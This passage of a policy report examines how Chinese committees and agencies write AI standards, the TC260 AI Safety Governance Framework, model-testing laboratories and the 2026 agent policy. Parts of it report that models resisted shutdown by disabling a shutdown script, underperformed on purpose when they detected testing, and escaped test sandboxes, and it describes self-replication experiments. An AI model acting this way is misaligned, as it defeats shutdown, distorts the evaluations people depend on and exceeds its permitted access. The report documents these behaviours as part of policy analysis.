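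The history of the guide suggests that MIIT gained influence over it. In the English edition of the previous version, the 2020 *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*, the SAC is the first signatory and MIIT the last, after the CAC, the NDRC and MOST. MIIT's science department published the new draft alone in January 2024, according to CSET. MIIT was then the first signatory of the final version, and MOST was no longer a signatory. This is consistent with the 2023 transfer of responsibility for industrial technology from MOST to MIIT, so MIIT did not necessarily win a new dispute.

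The contents also moved towards industry. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) prints the 2020 and 2024 schemes side by side. The 2020 scheme had entries for public security, courts and gaming, which the 2024 scheme lacks. Manufacturing grew from a single entry to one of the seven main parts.

The National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, which dates from 2018, coordinates the committees. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025*, it plans the national system and decides which committee handles which technical content. Yang, then president of CESI, presented the group's work report in July 2025. CESI also runs two of the committees whose subjects the group assigns.

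The General Group and TC28/SC42 listed 280 current and planned standards in July 2025 and 344 in December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The December total included 136 national standards and 208 sector standards. With so many standards, two groups could easily end up working on the same problem.

### Competition or division of labour

*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, offers one explanation for such overlaps. They studied how the Chinese state made large energy decisions and found that authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces. Many of these were equal in rank and could not simply give each other orders, so officials had to bargain, each defending their own organisation's budget and tasks. This account became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

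For standards, this account predicts that an agency without a committee will want one. It also predicts that committees will start drafts on fashionable subjects even when others have already begun, that each institute will promote its own tests, and that boundaries will be clear only where somebody senior has imposed them.

The alternative is that the government planned the arrangement, based on the 2024 guide. In that case, we would expect each subject to belong to one committee, or to several that handle different aspects of it. We would also expect the General Group to stop duplicate projects, and later standards to build on earlier ones.

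Both accounts allow for some overlap, so they are hard to test with a list of committees. It is more useful to look at what happens when two committees write about the same thing than to count the committees, which proves little because a complicated technology may need many.

### Who writes the tests for robots

Embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot's, gives a good test. At least four committees work on it:

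| Committee | Draft or project | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TC28/SC42 | System specification | Definitions; requirements and evaluation methods for perception, planning, action, interaction and learning |
| TC28/SC42 | Intelligence grading | Levels of ability and how to assign them |
| TC28/SC42 | Data quality | What data to collect from robots and human movement, and how |
| TC28's new embodied AI group | General performance requirements and test methods | Performance of embodied systems |
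| MIIT/TC1 | Benchmark testing methods | Standard tests for embodied systems |
| TC260 | Security requirements, proposed in 2025 | Security of embodied systems |
| MIIT/TC8, for humanoid robots | Standards framework, February 2026 | Core technologies, components, whole systems and safety |

Much of this work is divided sensibly between the committees. A rule on the quality of training data, for example, does not overlap with one on protecting a robot from hackers. The duplication is in performance testing, where TC28/SC42's system specification, the project in TC28's new group and MIIT/TC1's benchmark all cover how to measure what a robot can do.

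MIIT/TC1 was further ahead than TC28. By December 2025 its benchmark was awaiting publication, and CAICT had used it for a first round of tests with nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot. Six companies completed the evaluation. TC28 created its embodied AI group in May 2026. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the group discussed a project on general performance and test methods at its first session. A planner who wanted a single set of tests would have had good reason to ask whether TC28's project was needed.

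There is also some evidence of planning. MIIT's project for collecting robot data is numbered 2024-1326T-SJ, and the benchmark is numbered 2024-1328T-YD. SJ marks a sector standard for electronics, CESI's field, and YD marks one for telecommunications, CAICT's field. The numbers are only two apart, so the ministry probably approved the projects in the same batch and gave each institute a share.

Judging by their scopes, the drafts address the same question, but they do not necessarily conflict, because two tests can measure different abilities or use the same method under different names. TC28/SC42's grading system was also still changing. CESI described five levels in July 2025, and by December the draft had six, from L0 to L5. If the institutes keep separate scales, a manufacturer may have to pay for two tests, and a factory manager will learn very little by comparing one robot's CESI level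 with another's CAICT score.

The overlap could become a conflict because a sector standard may not duplicate a recommended national one. According to CCSA (2024), ministries should also not make sector standards for technical requirements that cross ministries and industries. TC28 is writing most of its robot drafts as non-binding guidance documents (GB/Z), which do not count as recommended national standards, so MIIT/TC1 can keep its benchmark for now. But SESEC observes that GB/Z documents increasingly serve as a step towards formal national standards. If TC28's test methods became formal national standards, the ministry would have to explain why its own sector benchmark should remain.

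In December 2025, MIIT added another committee, MIIT/TC8, for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Its 76 members include robot makers and research institutes, according to SESEC. Xie, the ministry's chief engineer, chairs it, and the Chinese Institute of Electronics runs the secretariat. CESI is also represented, by a deputy secretary-general, according to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

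### Rivalry inside one ministry

The planned division of labour explains the limits of TC260's work fairly well. In CESI's map of the field, one national committee handles chip performance and another handles datasets. TC260 handles generative AI security and the labelling of AI content, while TC28 handles trustworthiness and management. For machine learning, computer vision, speech, agents and embodied AI, however, the map lists both TC28 and MIIT/TC1 without dividing the work between them.

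The same report lists 21 finished and planned national standards on safety and governance. Fourteen have the prefix "Cybersecurity technology", which TC260 uses, and the other seven appear to be TC28's. Even here the two committees' work overlaps. In October 2025 TC28/SC42's standard for assessing an organisation's ability to manage AI risks was published as GB/T 46347-2025. USITO (2026) reports that in August 2026 TC260 released for comment a draft standard for assessing the maturity of AI security capability. Both appear to grade how well an organisation is prepared. CESI runs the secretariats behind both, so a struggle between institutes cannot explain the overlap. The CAC and MIIT may each want their own assessment, or the drafters may see risk management and security as separate jobs.

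None of the 21 titles mentions weapons, attacks carried out by AI, or loss of human control. Titles are weak evidence of what the texts contain, but CESI's own security benchmark for large models has a similar emphasis, covering legal compliance, "value alignment" and privacy. The three committees have so far produced more tests of quality and ordinary security than of frontier AI risk.

Competition is the better explanation for MIIT/TC1 and TC28, but it is between two MIIT institutes, CESI and CAICT, rather than between ministries. Both test products. CESI has evaluated large models for ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, and compiled a list of approved models for state-owned companies. It also helps the oil company Sinopec and the electricity company State Grid choose models. CAICT has its Fangsheng platform and its robot benchmark. Like CATARC, each institute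 has a commercial reason to favour standards built on its own tests.

This is an inference from their incentives, and no public document records a quarrel between them. SESEC suggests only "possibly competition" between MIIT/TC1 and TC28/SC42. According to SESEC, the CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, praised a clear division of responsibilities between MIIT/TC1 and the CCSA's AI committee in July 2025. But Wen also advises MIIT/TC1, and both committees come from the telecommunications side of the ministry, so his remark is not evidence about relations with CESI.

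MIIT may also tolerate the rivalry on purpose, because two institutes can try out different tests quickly and the ministry can later promote the one that companies find useful. How the committees handle the robot benchmark should help show which explanation is right. If TC28 cites or adopts MIIT/TC1's method in its national standard, the committees are coordinating. If both tests survive with separate certificates, the institutes are probably protecting their own business.

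### Three routes abroad

The same division continues in international standards work. CESI works mainly through ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). China's TC28/SC42 is the domestic counterpart of that subcommittee and is numbered after it. CAICT works through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that set the requirements for 5G. TC260 has just begun to organise its own channel for international work.

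China's position differs greatly between the two established routes, ISO/IEC and the ITU. CESI counted 81 ISO/IEC standards on AI in July 2025. European Union countries had led 31 of them, China nine and the United States eight. China had registered over 100 experts and the United States more than 400. In the ITU group for AI in multimedia applications, China had led 96 of 100 standards, South Korea three and Brazil one.

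The ITU figure has the same weakness as a count of 3GPP documents. When one country writes nearly everything, the others have probably put their effort elsewhere. Leadership posts in ISO/IEC may give China more influence, because European and American companies also follow that work. By December 2025, Chinese experts led the ISO/IEC working groups on data and on computational methods, and had led work on six published standards. One of the six covers the controllability of automated AI systems, which is closer to the problem of losing control than most of the domestic titles are.

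Chinese and international standards influence each other. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are helping to write an ISO/IEC standard on the risks of generative AI, and they used its framework for a Chinese national proposal. They told a TC28/SC42 meeting that the technical content would need substantial changes to suit China, so the national standard would probably not count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard before ISO and the IEC finished theirs. SESEC attributes this partly to a wish for a "first-mover advantage". A foreign company that meets the international standard would still have to check the Chinese one line by line.

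CAICT's robot benchmark took the other route. MIIT/TC1 had started it as an ITU project before the sector standard appeared in China. This route lets MIIT/TC1 seek international standing for a method that China's national committee has not adopted.

TC260 set up its study group on international cybersecurity standards at its meeting in Zhuhai in spring 2026. The group compares Chinese and foreign standards and helps prepare Chinese proposals, according to SESEC. Its chair, Lin Ning, works at CESI, so the institute is involved in this route too. TC260 had already hosted more than 30 experts from ISO/IEC committees on security and consumer protection at its meeting in Kunming in September 2025. They came from Germany, the United States, Britain, France and other countries.

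### What foreign companies can and cannot do

Foreign companies can join some of this work through their Chinese subsidiaries. The 89 members of TC260's AI security group include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm's office equipment business. Their engineers can see proposals early, point out requirements that no product could meet and suggest other wording. Siemens was also the only foreign company that helped draft the general requirements and testing parts of TC28/SC42's national standard for large models.

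Companies outside the committees can comment when a draft becomes public. TC260 allowed two months for comments on the AI security maturity draft and six others, until 25 October 2026, and USITO called on American companies to respond. By then the drafters have usually settled the structure, so a comment is more likely to change a definition than to remove a test.

Membership gives foreign companies little power to stop a standard. A handful of them among 89 members could hardly block a draft by themselves, and the SAC or the State Council decides on the final national text. MIIT's committees look less open to foreign companies. All the companies in MIIT/TC8 are Chinese-owned, although foreign manufacturers also make robots, and press reports on MIIT/TC1's founding name only Chinese companies.

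Foreign members also cannot expect to change the programme's aims. TC28's work on compatibility between chips and software is partly meant to weaken what CESI calls the "ecosystem monopoly" of Nvidia's chips and the American programming frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. At TC28/SC42's meeting in December 2025, a CESI official described a future in which China supplies its own chips, models and test methods. An American company's subsidiary may improve the wording of a standard with this purpose, but its parent could lose sales if the standard succeeds. There is also a political risk. TC28's vice-chairs include military and defence-industry officials, so a foreign company or laboratory may have to explain at home why it is helping the committee.

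SESEC advises foreign companies to take part before a document gains legal force, and to stop judging Chinese standards by their current grade alone. GB/Z documents used to attract little notice, but in 2026 the SAC presented two sets of them at an official press conference, one on grading AI devices and one on connecting AI agents. Members of TC28/SC42 had said both sets might later become recommended or even mandatory national standards.

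## The AI Safety Governance Framework and the laboratories that test models

TC260's test for chatbots leaves out nearly all severe risks, but the committee covers many of them in another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists the harms AI could cause and suggests countermeasures. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, and the newer ones deal with weapons knowledge, models that deceive their testers and loss of human control. But companies do not have to follow the framework, and the Chinese laboratories that test models for these dangers cannot stop a release.

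### How TC260 sorts the risks

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, with the stated aim of promoting consensus on AI safety among governments, companies, research institutes and individuals. The committee sorted risks by origin. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, as when a chatbot leaks its training data. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, gives bias, tampering and poor interpretability as examples. Application risks come from how people use AI, as when a fraudster uses a working chatbot to write letters. TC260 divided these into risks to networks, the physical world, human thinking and ethics.

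Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that version 2.0 added derivative risks, such as the effects of AI on employment and ethics. Version 3.0 keeps the three groups and gives agents and robots their own headings.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
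|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Inherent; application | Adds derivative risks | Same groups, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Open models | Little or nothing | Flaws spread to products built on the model; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and emergency stops | Adds reported cases of models that resisted shutdown or deceived testers |
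| Grading of risks | None | Three factors | Same three factors; reportedly five grades |

### Weapons, open models and loss of control

Version 1.0 named nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles among the dangers, and Version 2.0 discusses them in more depth. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses. TC260 was particularly concerned that terrorists could gather such knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers.

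One of TC260's countermeasures is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This would help prevent a model from memorising a recipe, but it would not by itself stop the model from finding the same recipe in a document it retrieves. A capable model may also work out missing steps from ordinary chemistry and biology, which no developer would want to remove from the data.

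The countermeasure for open models was even weaker. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and retrain it. In version 2.0, TC260 noted that this makes it easier for criminals to build malicious models and that a flaw in one popular model can spread to every product built on it. It proposed to "strengthen" the assessment of such flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. They still consider the passage important because the government generally supports open models and had not discussed their risks so authoritatively before.

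TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes the problem more frankly, listing the ways users can remove, weaken or get around an open model's safeguards and adding that the developer cannot update all the copies. It also criticises closed models because the company alone sets the safety rules and outsiders can hardly audit them. According to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a state television programme, version 3.0 sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. It is hard to see who would enforce these prohibitions against an anonymous user with a copy on a private computer.

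TC260's treatment of loss of control has moved from speculation towards reported events. A Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, compares the first two versions of the framework. In 2024 TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first. It also proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, and put human control first in a new list of principles for trustworthy AI.

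By 2026 TC260 could cite cases from the industry. One model reportedly changed or disabled the script that was supposed to shut it down and continued its task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Another broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. This sounds like the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026. In the preface, TC260 also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

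These cases make testing harder. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, a good result may only show that it behaved well during the test. TC260 describes such behaviour as a challenge to the validity of safety evaluations.

The framework also covers much that falls under the word *anquan* but that few Western researchers would call AI safety. It lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the inherent risks, because a country that loses its supply can no longer rely on its AI systems. OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site, reports that the same document also includes threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity and "information cocoons".

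### Who wrote it and why it binds nobody

TC260 released the first version alone and version 2.0 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, which coordinates the response to cyberattacks and belongs to the CAC's system. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) reports that CNCERT led the drafting under the CAC's guidance. Jiang's *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025) describes a joint effort with AI institutions, research institutes and companies. The framework's acknowledgements include Alibaba, Huawei, and influential technical institutes, laboratories and universities.

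The official notice on version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names different bodies as the main drafters: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. It does not mention CNCERT, which could still be among the unnamed "professional institutions". Both named bodies have ties to the CAC, so the regulator has stayed closely involved whichever institute did the writing.

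None of the three versions TC260 issued is a standard under the Standardization Law. They have no GB or GB/T code, and no regulation obliges developers to comply with them. Wen expects them to matter anyway, because an official inspecting a company may judge it against the framework, and a company that follows the framework may win customers' trust. Voluntary standards gain force in China in the same way, but this works best when the text contains a measurement. An inspector can check whether a chatbot refused 285 of 300 questions, but has nothing to count when the text says only to "prevent loss of control."

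To make the framework more usable, TC260 grades a risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, and asks the regulators of each industry to adapt the scheme. This works well for a diagnostic tool in thousands of hospitals, which would score high on use and scale. It works less well for a dangerous research model that only 20 engineers can access, because the model would score low on scale even though a single theft could quickly widen its use.

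### The laboratories that test for severe risks

The organisations that do the testing have very different specialities:

| Tester | Position | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Institute under MIIT | Tests of model output on its Fangsheng platform; industry commitments |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Evaluation tools and tests for dangerous abilities |
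| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Research institute led by the scientist Zeng Yi | Risk research and international reports |
| CNCERT | Emergency centre in the CAC's system | Response to cyber incidents; records of software flaws |

CAICT mostly tests ordinary content and behaviour, but it has shown some interest in more distant dangers. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, one Fangsheng benchmark apparently checks whether a model appeals for its own rights, and a CAICT report on the platform cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI taking over. The Shanghai laboratory's SALAD-Bench covers persuasion and manipulation as well as weapons. Both sets of questions test what a model is willing to answer more than what it could do for a user who has removed its safeguards.

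Beijing-AISI works more on risk policy. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the writing group for the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Beijing-AISI staff and colleagues at Renmin University formed the core of the group, and experts from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax also contributed. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, against thresholds that developers set in advance. It also recommends that people remain able to take over the system, reduce its functions, restore an earlier version or shut it down.

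This is close to what Western specialists ask of frontier developers, and people from leading Chinese companies helped to produce it, but it is only advice. The World Internet Conference describes the conclusions as scholarly assessments that do not represent the position of any institution or country. The paper's examples of developers' safety frameworks come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and none come from Chinese companies.

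### Two evaluations with opposite headlines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the broadest Chinese evaluation of severe risks. It tested recent Chinese and American models in seven areas. For each area the researchers asked where someone would deploy the model, who might cause the harm and which ability would make it possible. They then set a yellow line as an early warning that called for stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red line at which development or deployment should stop.

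No model crossed a red line, but the results below that level varied:

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |

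The result on biological and chemical risks is the least reassuring and the least certain, because the researchers wanted more detailed study of how an attacker would proceed. Models have also improved greatly at cyberattacks and long tasks since mid-2025, so a reassuring result from then is no evidence about the models of late 2026.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a December 2024 paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, had reached a much more alarming conclusion about one of these areas. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both open models of moderate size. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer and told it to copy itself without human help. A trial succeeded only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Qwen in nine out of ten.

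By Fudan's measure, two fairly weak models had crossed a red line in 2024, while by the Shanghai laboratory's measure no model had in 2025. The two teams disagreed mostly about where to draw the line. Copying files a model can already access is much easier than escaping from a company's data centre, finding money for new servers and avoiding discovery. Before acting on such tests, a regulator would have to decide which of these tasks counts, and TC260 has not published a threshold that settles this.

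Neither evaluation could have prevented a release. Llama and Qwen had been available to download for months when the Fudan team published its results, and the Shanghai laboratory also tested models already in use. The red line is the laboratory's own recommendation, so a developer whose model crossed it would have had no legal duty to suspend anything.

The best-known recent problem with a Chinese model arose in a British test environment, not a Chinese laboratory. Researchers told of the incident in The Standard, which reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the sandbox, or isolated test environment, of Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident.

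### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). They promised to set up safety teams, manage risks, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and research frontier safety. The commitments are sensible, but a company could meet most of them with a small team and a few tests of its own choice.

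The alliance's secretariat, CAICT, presented an expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. IT之家 (2025) reports in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that the new text adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing.

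That plan is the main sign of any check on compliance, but it is weak evidence that companies kept their word, because it describes what CAICT intended to do in 2025 rather than what it found. A longer list of signatories would not help much either, since signing takes little effort. A more useful record would show, for each company, which dangerous abilities it tested for before a release, who repeated the tests and what the company changed afterwards. Publishing a bad result would also be awkward for CAICT, because the companies belong to the alliance it helps to run and may buy its tests.

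### Several agencies watch for the same problems

On 26 August 2026 MIIT's vice-minister Xin Guobin described the ministry's plans for AI up to 2030. According to World Journal's *產業升級 中國成功研製200項AI關鍵標準*, the plans include monitoring AI safety risks, sharing information, issuing alerts and dealing with incidents. The ministry also wants to build and use a database of vulnerabilities in AI products.

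China already had several national databases of software flaws. CNCERT runs one, a testing centre linked to the Ministry of State Security runs another, and MIIT has had its own since 2021. World Journal does not explain how the AI database would relate to them. It may extend MIIT's existing one. But a company that discovers a way around its chatbot's safeguards might not know whether to report it to MIIT, which oversees the industry, or through the system run by the CAC, which oversees the service.

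Guidance for companies also overlaps. In April 2026 the AIIA published a guide to the risks of deploying one class of AI agents, according to GMT8 Press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026). TC260 issued its own guidelines on deploying and using agents on 1 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records. CAICT has had a separate AI safety framework since 2022, two years before TC260's. In January 2026, four months after TC260 published version 2.0 of its framework, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) still described the industry as urgently needing an overall framework for action.

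The agencies may still cooperate despite this duplication. TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to the safe use of AI, lists among its drafters CESI, CNCERT, the CAC's support centre, several MIIT institutes and the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, which is closely linked to the Shanghai laboratory. The same specialists evidently meet often. Two databases may also cover more than one would, if they exchange entries.

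The larger weakness is that a vulnerability database suits only some dangers. A flaw that lets a stranger read someone's chat history is easy to describe, and the company can repair it. A model's ability to help with a pathogen isn't a defect of this kind, because it may come from the same knowledge that makes the model useful to biologists. No one can patch it or, if the model is open, recall the copies.

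### The warnings of September 2026

Senior officials have begun to talk about these dangers in public. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes, bypass safety limits and attack real production systems. Later that month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and called for comprehensive improvements to AI security. The Standard reports both statements.

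The two officials had different dangers in mind. Wang described behaviour that any frontier model might show, including a Chinese one, and two weeks later TC260 included much the same behaviour in version 3.0. Chen was worried about an adversary using foreign models, a threat his ministry would consider its responsibility in any case. His argument supports better defences and perhaps faster development of Chinese models, but not holding back Chinese developers.

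The two statements show that concern about frontier models has spread from the academics and advisers who first raised it to a regulator and a minister backed by large organisations, though neither statement, as Reuters reported it, announced a new legal power. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently.

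### A working plan or a list without an enforcer

Supporters of the framework can point to the work on standards that followed each version. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out, and within the next nine months some of those standards, on labelling AI-made content, had taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster. They also think its main audience is domestic, because the CAC launched version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the second version as a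 move from a static list of risks to a method that covers the whole life of an AI system.

On this view, the framework does not need to be law. The committee first names a problem, its members then develop a test, and a regulator adopts the test once companies can pass it. Standards are also easier to revise than laws, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

The sceptical case starts with the order in which the standards appeared. Labelling came first, and it serves the CAC's long-standing interest in controlling information. TC260's chatbot test became a national standard in 2025, after version 1.0 of the framework, but its main text dropped the earlier sentence about AI that deceives people or helps to make weapons. In version 3.0 the committee still promises only to "actively study" common norms for catastrophic risks, so the framework can grow more detailed every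 September without obliging anyone to act on it.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped to write version 3.0, confirms part of this criticism. He says that China urgently needs routine professional testing of safeguards, of contaminated training data and of backdoors in open-source components. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says that China has built a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, but the lack of routine testing that Wang describes is a large gap in that system.

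The evidence supports the optimists on ordinary risks, where the path from framework to standard to regulation is short and TC260 has used it several times. For weapons and loss of control, the sceptics have the better case so far. The framework describes these dangers well, but only a published standard that specifies a dangerous ability, a test for it and a failing mark would show that TC260's plan extends to them.

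### Nobody has the job of saying no

If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a new Chinese model could guide an amateur through producing a dangerous virus, it could tell the developer or publish a warning. CAICT could give the model a poor rating, and CNCERT could alert other agencies, but none of the three could forbid the release. The CAC could refuse to complete the filing of a public chatbot, most plausibly by treating the virus as a matter of national security. But it would be using a procedure designed to control content for a different purpose, and models used only internally are exempt. A developer that only uploads the weights for others to download may not be offering a service either.

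The party leadership could surely stop almost any Chinese company with a telephone call. The government has also shown that it will accept delays. The Standard reports that companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules. But in an emergency, somebody would still have to notice the danger in time and persuade the leadership to act. A standing power would require one agency to check for dangers and give it access to the model before release, a threshold for severe harm and the legal authority to block the release.

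The rules made since 2023 provide at most parts of this. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not introduce licensing for dangerous models. The ethics measures of March 2026 rely mainly on the developer's own review committee. A May 2026 policy on agents requires developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour, which leaves the decision with the company. Anthropic has suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

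The mandatory standard for AI agents that China has begun to draft could come closest, because nobody may sell a product that fails it, regardless of its political content. Whether the standard covers severe risks will depend on which tests the drafters include.

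## Rules and mandatory standards for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. If asked to arrange a business trip, it might search for trains, book a hotel, pay for both and add the dates to a calendar. An agent's mistake can empty a bank account or delete a folder, whereas a chatbot's is usually a bad answer. On 8 May 2026 the internet regulator (CAC), the economic planner (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued a joint policy for agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents. The CAC had already proposed a mandatory national standard for agent security.

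### What the Opinions promote

The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has 38 numbered items. Nineteen describe uses the three agencies want to encourage, and ten deal with safety and supervision. The rest cover research, technical standards, open-source software and ways of finding customers.

The agencies want agents to schedule factory production, catch credit-card fraud, grade homework, dispatch rescue teams and help courts draft documents. Under online information, they list moderating content and guiding public opinion, which is the CAC's own field. They also want agents to run on Chinese operating systems and open-source chips, and they plan an "intelligent internet" in which agents register, find one another and make payments.

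The Opinions contain no numerical target. The target of 70 percent adoption by 2027 in Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) comes from AI Plus, the plan to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) applies the target to smart devices, agents and similar applications together, and the Chinese text raises it to 90 percent by 2030. Sales of new phones could bring China much closer to the target even if few owners let an agent do anything important.

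Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the policy as a familiar combination of faster development and stronger security. Geopolitechs thinks the policy gives more weight to faster development and sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

### Which decisions stay with the user

Item 6 divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Users have a right to know what an agent decides by itself and to overrule it, and the agent may not go beyond what they authorised.

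The agencies did not sort any specific decisions into these groups. For the business trip, the agent could plausibly compare timetables alone but would need permission to pay. It is less clear whether the user could give that permission once for every ticket under 1,000 yuan or would have to confirm each purchase. Constant requests would annoy people, who would soon approve them without reading. A right to overrule the agent also helps little once it has sent the email or bought a non-refundable ticket.

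Item 7 therefore adds rules built into the agent and records of its behaviour that others can check, possibly using blockchain. Good records would help establish whether the user, the developer or the hotel's booking system caused a mistake.

### Loss of control as an operating fault

Item 8 lists loss of control alongside poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampered algorithms and software flaws. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official mentions *xingwei shikong* (行为失控, "loss of control over behaviour") together with leaked data and unauthorised actions. This sounds more like an agent deleting the wrong files than one permanently escaping human control. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework does describe the latter danger. The agencies promise to study security tests for agents and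 to "explore" an evaluation system.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think the catastrophic scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. This argument is good for an office assistant but weaker for an agent skilled at breaking into computers, which may obtain permissions that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only two months after the Opinions came out.

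### A policy without penalties

The Opinions set no effective date and no penalties. The separate measures on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026, which some websites mistakenly give as the date when enforcement of the Opinions began. Much of the text lists things to study, explore, support or encourage.

Press accounts can make the policy sound stricter than it is. Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, writes that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In the translation, this passage is in the chapter on technical foundations and is about developing security tools. It places no duty on any particular company.

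Item 11 comes closest to regulation. For sensitive sectors, the CAC's system and each sector's regulator are to decide where agents may operate, and they may use filing, testing and product recalls. They must act under existing laws and standards, so the Opinions do not create these powers. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on companies and platforms to regulate themselves.

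| Who | Task under the Opinions |
|---|---|
| CAC's system with sector regulators | Decide on permitted uses in sensitive sectors; apply filing, testing and recalls |
| CAC, NDRC and MIIT together | Coordinate the work, write supporting policies and monitor progress |
| Testing and certification bodies | Check functions, performance and compliance, and recognise one another's results |
| Industry associations and companies | Write rules for themselves; run voluntary credit ratings |

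The text does not assign separate tasks to the NDRC and MIIT. Their usual work suggests that the NDRC will focus on promoting the use of agents and MIIT on industrial standards, but the CAC and the health and banking regulators would have the power to keep an agent out of a hospital or a bank.

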